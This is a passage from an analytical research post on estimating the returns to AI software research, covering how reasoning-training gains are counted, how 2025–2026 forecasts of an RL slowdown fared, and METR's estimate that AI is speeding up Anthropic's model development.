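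Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed score avoids that assumption, since longer answers directly increase the compute counted. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 relies partly on such a measure. But the measure leaves out any task that no earlier model could do with any amount of compute, and reasoning training may have helped most on those tasks.

Tadepalli accounts for reasoning gains by giving capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, its own returns parameter. Its central estimate is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. In 80% of the simulations, the efficiency parameter was the lower of the two and therefore limited progress. In those cases, a reasoning gain that only widened the range of possible tasks would not change the outcome. Longer chains of thought could even make the outcome worse if they lowered the efficiency parameter, because a fall of a tenth would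 take its central estimate below 1.

I would expect many disagreements about r to come down to this choice.

### Which benchmarks?

Ho and Berg's estimates of the reasoning gain range from none to a hundredfold, depending on the model and benchmark. Over two years, that range alone moves the returns parameter, r, from 1.6 to 4.9. An estimate of r based on pretraining loss would not include the reasoning gain.

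The ideal benchmark would be AI research itself, but no long series of such measurements exists. Mathematics and software engineering are the usual substitutes, but they rank different models first. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics in September 2026, while Claude Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering by 167 to 164.

Much of the gain may count toward the estimate because, as Chan and colleagues point out, AI agents can quickly test whether a change to an AI system helped, which is the kind of feedback that reasoning training needs. This applies better to making code run faster than to deciding which experiments are worth running. A cautious estimate would therefore apply the mathematics gain only to the part of AI research that a computer can grade.

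### Researchers who changed fields

Total staff numbers don't show how many people moved from older work into reasoning research. Suppose that 1% of researchers worked on reasoning at the start, and that their number grew tenfold a year while the total doubled. After two years, they would make up 25% of the total, and the number doing older work would have grown by only 74% a year. If that older work still tripled efficiency every year, its r would be 2.0.

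So r is 2.0 for the older work and 0.5 for reasoning, but the combined estimate is 3.2, higher than either. This happens because the reasoning gain counts in full towards output, while the rapid growth of a small group barely affects the total input. This cannot continue for long, because at the same rates reasoning research would need more than the entire workforce by the end of the third year.

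Staff counts also leave out many of the people responsible for the gain. Ho thinks better data may account for most software progress, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including training environments. Chan and colleagues count better environments as software advances. Anyone who agrees should count the people who build them as research input, even though many work for outside suppliers. If suppliers have grown faster than the AI companies, including them lowers the estimate of r. Including academic researchers probably raises it, since Ho and Whitfill expect that the number of academics has grown more slowly.

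Experimental compute is the other large input. In one version of their estimate, Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Measured in natural logarithms, compute spending grew by 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, total input grew by about 1.15 a year. Dividing efficiency growth by input growth gives an r of 0.96.

That software figure leaves out reasoning training. Adding the full tenfold gain over two years raises r to 2.0, and adding half raises it to 1.5, so with these data, whether r is above 1 depends on whether reasoning gains are counted. If the stock of chips is fixed, however, the threshold is 3 under Ho and Whitfill's middle assumption about how well researchers can replace compute, and all three estimates of r are below it.

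### Was 2024 to 2026 an unusual period?

The argument for including the whole gain from reasoning training is that research has always advanced in bursts. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that better algorithms made language models about 3,360 times as efficient to train over roughly a decade. The switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, or 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Efficiency grew about 2.3-fold a year with that switch included and 1.3-fold without it. If research input doubled every year, r would be 1.2 with the switch and 0.3 without it. Anyone who excludes reasoning training as a one-off event should therefore explain why they still count the Transformer.

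New methods have also arrived fairly often. A reader replying to Epoch AI's newsletter pointed out that each time progress seemed about to slow in the past five years, developers found something new to scale, from pretraining through human-preference data and training environments to longer thinking. According to *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a steady interval between major innovations would be evidence against rapidly diminishing returns, as would the appearance of something new to optimise, such as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It describes such evidence as relatively weak, because past progress reveals little about how hard undiscovered ideas will be to find.

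Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) counter in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that technologies tend to improve fastest when they are new. In their model, a system's ability depends on its base ability multiplied by a term for reasoning, and each follows its own S-shaped curve. Gains in reasoning can replace gains from base models as those level off, so the product keeps rising and looks like steady growth. They prove that in a simplified version with several evenly spaced curves, growth continues until the last curve passes its midpoint and then levels off. Extrapolating the trend therefore assumes that new methods will keep arriving. Ge and colleagues accept that they may, since breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, but see no guarantee.

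The window looks even more unusual when a forecast holds compute fixed, as forecasts of a software intelligence explosion do. Catch-up scaling of RL, for example, ends permanently once RL receives the optimal share of a fixed compute budget. Ho adds that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. If new methods become useful only as models grow, a company with a fixed stock of chips will find fewer useful methods.

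This is a good reason to use a lower r for a software intelligence explosion than for a world in which compute keeps growing. Future methods could still help, because a company could shift part of a fixed compute budget to a new stage of training that has received little compute. It could not do this many times, because each new stage takes compute from the others.

Historical data cannot settle how often to expect such a method. Suppose reasoning training was the only method with gains this large in ten years, and that such methods arrive at random at a constant average rate. A 90% confidence interval for the average wait between them then runs from about two years to almost two centuries. In the example, r could therefore be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.2, which covers the entire disagreement. Counting the Transformer as a second arrival would narrow the interval somewhat, but whoever makes the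 estimate would have to decide which other changes qualify.

The reasoning gain may also be incomplete. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* discusses the argument that companies have so far scaled up RL compute on poor training environments, and that good ones would bring another jump. If so, the total gain would be larger than early estimates but spread over a longer period, which could raise or lower the estimate of r.

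### How published estimates deal with this

Forethought's factor of 1.45 for post-training is a guess from a range of 1 to 2. Davidson kept it modest partly because post-training might have steeply diminishing returns if the base model stayed the same. In the example, the factor raises r from 1.6 to 2.3, close to the value obtained by crediting half of the reasoning gain to software.

Forethought's factor of 9/16, which removes easy gains that depended on larger hardware, comes from two estimates of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI measured the compute needed to reach one fixed level of ability and found a doubling time of 16 months. The slower figure should include fewer of the improvements that work only on bigger machines. Applying this adjustment as well lowers r in the example to 1.3, below its starting value.

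Both factors are uncertain, and the second comes from a field with no reasoning models. The scale effect in language models could be far larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that a decade of better algorithms made training thousands of times more efficient at the scale of 2023 training runs, but perhaps only 20 times more efficient for very small runs. Ho warns that these results involve extrapolating from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude.

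Ryan Greenblatt includes post-training in a single yearly rate of software progress across all stages of training. He raised that rate from threefold to between three- and fourfold after DeepSeek-V3 and the first reasoning models. He also treats compute as an input to research, with a weight of 40%. With compute fixed, a corrected version of his calculation gives 0.79 for threefold progress and 0.99 for fourfold, compared with a threshold of 1. Even a small allowance for reasoning models therefore brings the result almost to the threshold, before any adjustment for AI researchers becoming more capable as well as more numerous.

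Ho makes the largest allowance for reasoning gains in his February 2026 estimate. Counting all training, including post-training, his best guess is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He says that replacing the older estimate of threefold a year should raise estimates of r several-fold. The ratio of the growth rates gives a smaller increase, a factor of 2.1, which raises r in the example from 1.6 to 3.3. His interval corresponds to an r from 1 to 5.6.

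The tenfold figure is safe to use only with input data from the same years. Ho notes that progress may have sped up with the recent rise of post-training. Dividing the recent rate by research growth averaged over a much longer period would combine fast output growth with slower input growth.

He also thinks existing estimates of r are too high because they ignore the growth of training compute, but he does not estimate by how much. After examining the evidence, he considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before, though he concedes that better training environments may depend less on scale than better model designs do.

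### Reporting r with and without reasoning gains

Since no single adjustment is clearly right, estimators should publish r both ways, together with the assumption that connects the two figures. A simple formula does this:

r = r₀ + s log₂G ÷ D

Here r₀ is the estimate without reasoning gains, G is the size of the gain, and s is the share of G that comes from better software. D is the number of times research input doubles between one such method and the next. The procedure has four steps.

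1. Estimate r₀ from output and input over the same years, leaving out reasoning gains and the people and compute that produced them.
2. Measure G on tasks that resemble AI research, and subtract the extra cost of running the model.
3. Choose s by comparing old and new training recipes at equal RL compute.
4. State D, and give results for several values of it.

Expressing D in doublings of research input, rather than years, matters once AI systems do the research. If new methods come from research effort, they will arrive sooner when that effort grows faster. But if they depend on larger computers, faster growth in research effort won't bring them sooner, and a forecast with fixed compute should leave them out.

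Anyone estimating returns also has to check whether r₀ includes the effect of earlier breakthroughs. If r₀ comes from a long series that includes the Transformer, it already reflects one large jump, so adding future jumps at the same rate would count the effect of such jumps twice.

In the example, research input doubles every year, so D is the same as the number of years between methods. With a tenfold gain, the formula gives these values:

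| Doublings of research input between methods | r if all of the gain is software | r if half is software |
|---|---|---|
| No further methods | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

Only one entry in the table exceeds 3, Ho and Whitfill's threshold for fixed compute. That entry holds only if every fourfold increase in research input brings another gain as large as the one from reasoning training, with none of it due to extra compute.

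## How have forecasts of a slowdown fared?

Forecasts that AI progress would slow during 2026 have failed so far. Forecasts about the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) have done better, where outsiders can check them. Most of the forecasters argued that RL compute would soon catch up with the rest of training and have to grow more slowly, and that capabilities would then improve more slowly too. The forecast about compute can be right even if capabilities keep improving as fast as before.

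### Forecasts based on compute

In May 2025, Epoch AI expected RL compute to catch up with the largest training runs by 2026, after which progress in reasoning models "may slow down". It assumed the gap was less than a thousandfold. At the growth rates of the time, a thousandfold gap would close in about 15 months and a hundredfold gap in about 10.

The compute forecast came true at xAI, judging by its launch chart, and at Cursor, but not at DeepSeek or Xiaomi. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published their compute shares, so the forecast is plausible but unconfirmed for the companies that matter most. The capability forecast is hard to refute because it uses the word "may", but record ECI scores showed no slowdown up to June 2026.

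An online comment from around August 2025 argued that RL compute had almost caught up with pretraining compute in Grok 4 and possibly in GPT-5. It estimated that if the acceleration from this catch-up ended soon, it would permanently move METR's older time-horizon trend forward by less than a year.

That limit now looks far too low. Starting from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023, doubling every seven months gives 3.7 hours by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is about a working week, or 40 hours, which the old trend would not reach for another two years. The comparison is rough because the 40-hour figure may not come from the same tasks, but Astra would be less than a year ahead of the trend only if its horizon were below about 12 hours.

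Toby Ord's forecast from November 2025 is harder to judge because it has no date. He allowed for one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before RL scaling stopped being cheap. o3 scored 6.5 points higher than o1 on Anthropic's capability index. The record score on Epoch AI's similar index rose by 12.5 points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, or about two jumps of that size. His forecast therefore allowed for all the gains up to June 2026, and only the models released since then begin to test it.

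The February 2026 post *METR Time Horizons* made the clearer prediction that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable fraction of compute spending. It calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and expected them to return to their pre-2024 pace of threefold. Its chart projected a doubling every seven months again by the end of 2026. The post expected models to keep their gains, which it put at about two years of ordinary progress.

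With a few weeks of 2026 left, the most recent reported doubling time is 3.6 months. There was some evidence of a slowdown earlier in the year, when Claude Opus 4.6 was on or slightly below the trend for 80% horizons, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Some readers of METR's data thought growth in 80% horizons had returned to its old rate after o3. If so, models' ability to do harder tasks was improving faster than their reliability.

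Poor measurement makes any verdict on time horizons less certain. Understanding AI warned that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact, because METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure Opus 4.6. METR stopped adding models to its original chart after Claude Mythos in May 2026, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). The later figures are good enough to show that growth did not collapse, but not to distinguish a doubling time of three months from one of four or five.

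### A forecast based on two S-curves

Ge and colleagues made the most precise prediction, in a preprint dated 9 February 2026. They presented it as a plausible alternative to METR's exponential trend and not as a rigorous forecast. Their model is

h = γ₁ × b(t) × (1 + γ₂ × q(t))

where h is the time horizon of a model released at time t, b is the ability of its base model and q is the quality of its reasoning. Both b and q follow S-shaped curves, and q is zero for models without reasoning training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution.

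The fit used 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The base curve passed its midpoint on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to pass its midpoint on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stayed close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off.

The S-curve's midpoint, June 2026, gives a rough estimate of the plateau. An S-curve is at half its maximum at its midpoint, so further gains in reasoning could at most double the horizon after that date. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 3.6 hours, it would have been about 10 hours in June 2026. Assuming the base curve had little growth left, the plateau would be no higher than about 20 hours, half the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra.

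Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve, which passed its midpoint on 6 June 2025. The longest horizon at that time was between o3's 2 hours and GPT-5's 3.6 hours, so this curve implies a maximum of five or six hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the preprint, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

This curve failed quickly even though it fitted the existing data far better than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair, because they minimised errors in the horizon itself while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. On Ge and colleagues' measure, a 10% error for GPT-5 counts several times as much as missing GPT-4's horizon entirely, so a handful of recent models determined the shape of their curve.

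The two-curve model also assumed that base models were already past their fastest growth, but OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply in the month the preprint appeared. Ge and colleagues had said that a new breakthrough would postpone the plateau, so the wrong dates don't refute their general argument.

| Forecast | RL compute | Capability | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Catches up by 2026, then grows fourfold a year | May slow afterwards | Compute: right for xAI, unconfirmed elsewhere. Capability: no slowdown |
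| Online comment, about August 2025 | Has nearly caught up | One-time shift of less than a year | Horizons about two years ahead of the old trend |
| Ord, November 2025 | Soon stops being cheap | One or two more jumps | About two jumps by June 2026; too early to judge |
| *METR Time Horizons*, February 2026 | Becomes a sizable share of spending | Seven-month doublings by the end of 2026 | Reported doubling time of 3.6 months |
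| Ge and colleagues, February 2026 | No forecast | Plateau from July 2026 | Reported horizon about twice the implied plateau |

People who expected fast progress also underestimated it. The AI Futures Project, whose members forecast when AI will automate coding, wrote in 2026 that coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than it had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

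### Why progress stayed fast

In the compute-based forecasts, capability from reinforcement learning followed one curve, which would flatten as RL compute grew more slowly. But companies kept changing the base model, the problems and the algorithm. Each change can start a new curve, so capability can keep rising even if total RL compute grows no faster than the budget.

Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd considered four explanations: chance, an unusually large increase in training compute, the model learning general skills for long tasks, and AI making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd thought chance and extra compute were the most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor,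 which suggests extra compute. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but published few details.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. A fivefold increase in model size is expensive to repeat. Skills for long tasks might keep improving as training tasks get longer. More productive researchers could speed up every part of training, including reasoning training. METR spent the autumn trying to measure that effect.

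### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

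Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than those of its competitors. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress afterwards, but that the unreleased models make this hard to believe.

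Anthropic's models improved faster without any unusual growth in training compute. METR confidently ruled out faster compute growth as the cause, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). This is the clearest evidence that a forecast about compute can be right even when the matching forecast about capability is wrong.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. It also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

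Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details about bottlenecks. METR is independent and took no payment for the work, but the public has to trust its judgment, particularly on the 80% figure. The benchmark evidence also covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

If METR is roughly right, the February post was also too cautious about how soon AI would speed up AI research. Its guess was that AI would roughly double the pace of research at AI companies once models had time horizons of about six months, perhaps in early 2028. Anthropic seems to have come close to that doubling in October 2026, when reported time horizons were nearer to a week.

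### How AI labour hides diminishing returns

If AI does more of the research each month, progress can stay fast even while each improvement takes more effort to find. Benchmark scores would not show that extra effort, because they measure only the output of research.

For example, in the growth model behind the returns parameter, with Forethought's values of 0.6 for λ and 1.2 for r, software efficiency would double once a year if research staff grew 1.78-fold each year, just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If AI then made each researcher 3.2 times as productive, efficiency would begin to double twice a year.

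Researchers now use up easy ideas twice as fast, so total research input has to grow 3.2-fold a year to sustain the new pace. Hiring still provides only 1.78-fold growth, so the rest must come from a growing boost from AI.

| Years after the speed-up | Efficiency doublings per year | Boost needed from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.2-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 5.7-fold |
| 2 | 2 | 10-fold |

Someone who looked only at capability would see steady, fast progress and no diminishing returns. If the boost stayed at 3.2-fold, progress would gradually fall back towards one doubling a year. An economist who counted only human staff would also overestimate the returns parameter, r. Efficiency doubles twice a year while staff numbers double 0.83 times, which gives an r of 2.4, twice the true value.

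In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) applies similar reasoning to METR's result. If software and training compute had each contributed half of Anthropic's earlier progress, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total without faster growth in compute. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, because AI may not explain the whole speed-up. If researchers and experimental compute matter equally, the boost to labour has to be the square of the software speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Several months of faster progress have also used up easy ideas, so Cotra thinks researchers may now need to be about ten times as productive.

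Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12-fold, but such reports are unreliable. An earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. In the spring, Todd cited a survey in which Anthropic's researchers put the boost from Mythos at about fourfold. Greenblatt estimated it at 1.6-fold, which would have made overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

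The evidence from counts of code is inconclusive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the figure still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled productivity, though some colleagues disagree. A rough doubling in spring would be too small to explain Mythos. This fits Anthropic's account that people made the main advances behind that model. AI labour more plausibly explains why progress stayed fast afterwards.

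Experimental compute can hide diminishing returns in the same way. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from experimental compute. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling the rate of progress then takes 7.4 times as much labour if experimental compute stays fixed, but only three times as much of each if both grow. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for growth in experimental compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

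AI labour could therefore have sustained the gains from reasoning training since 2025, even if each gain took more research effort than the last. Forecasters who expected diminishing returns may have judged correctly how much human researchers could achieve alone. Their main mistake may have been assuming that humans would still be doing most of the work.
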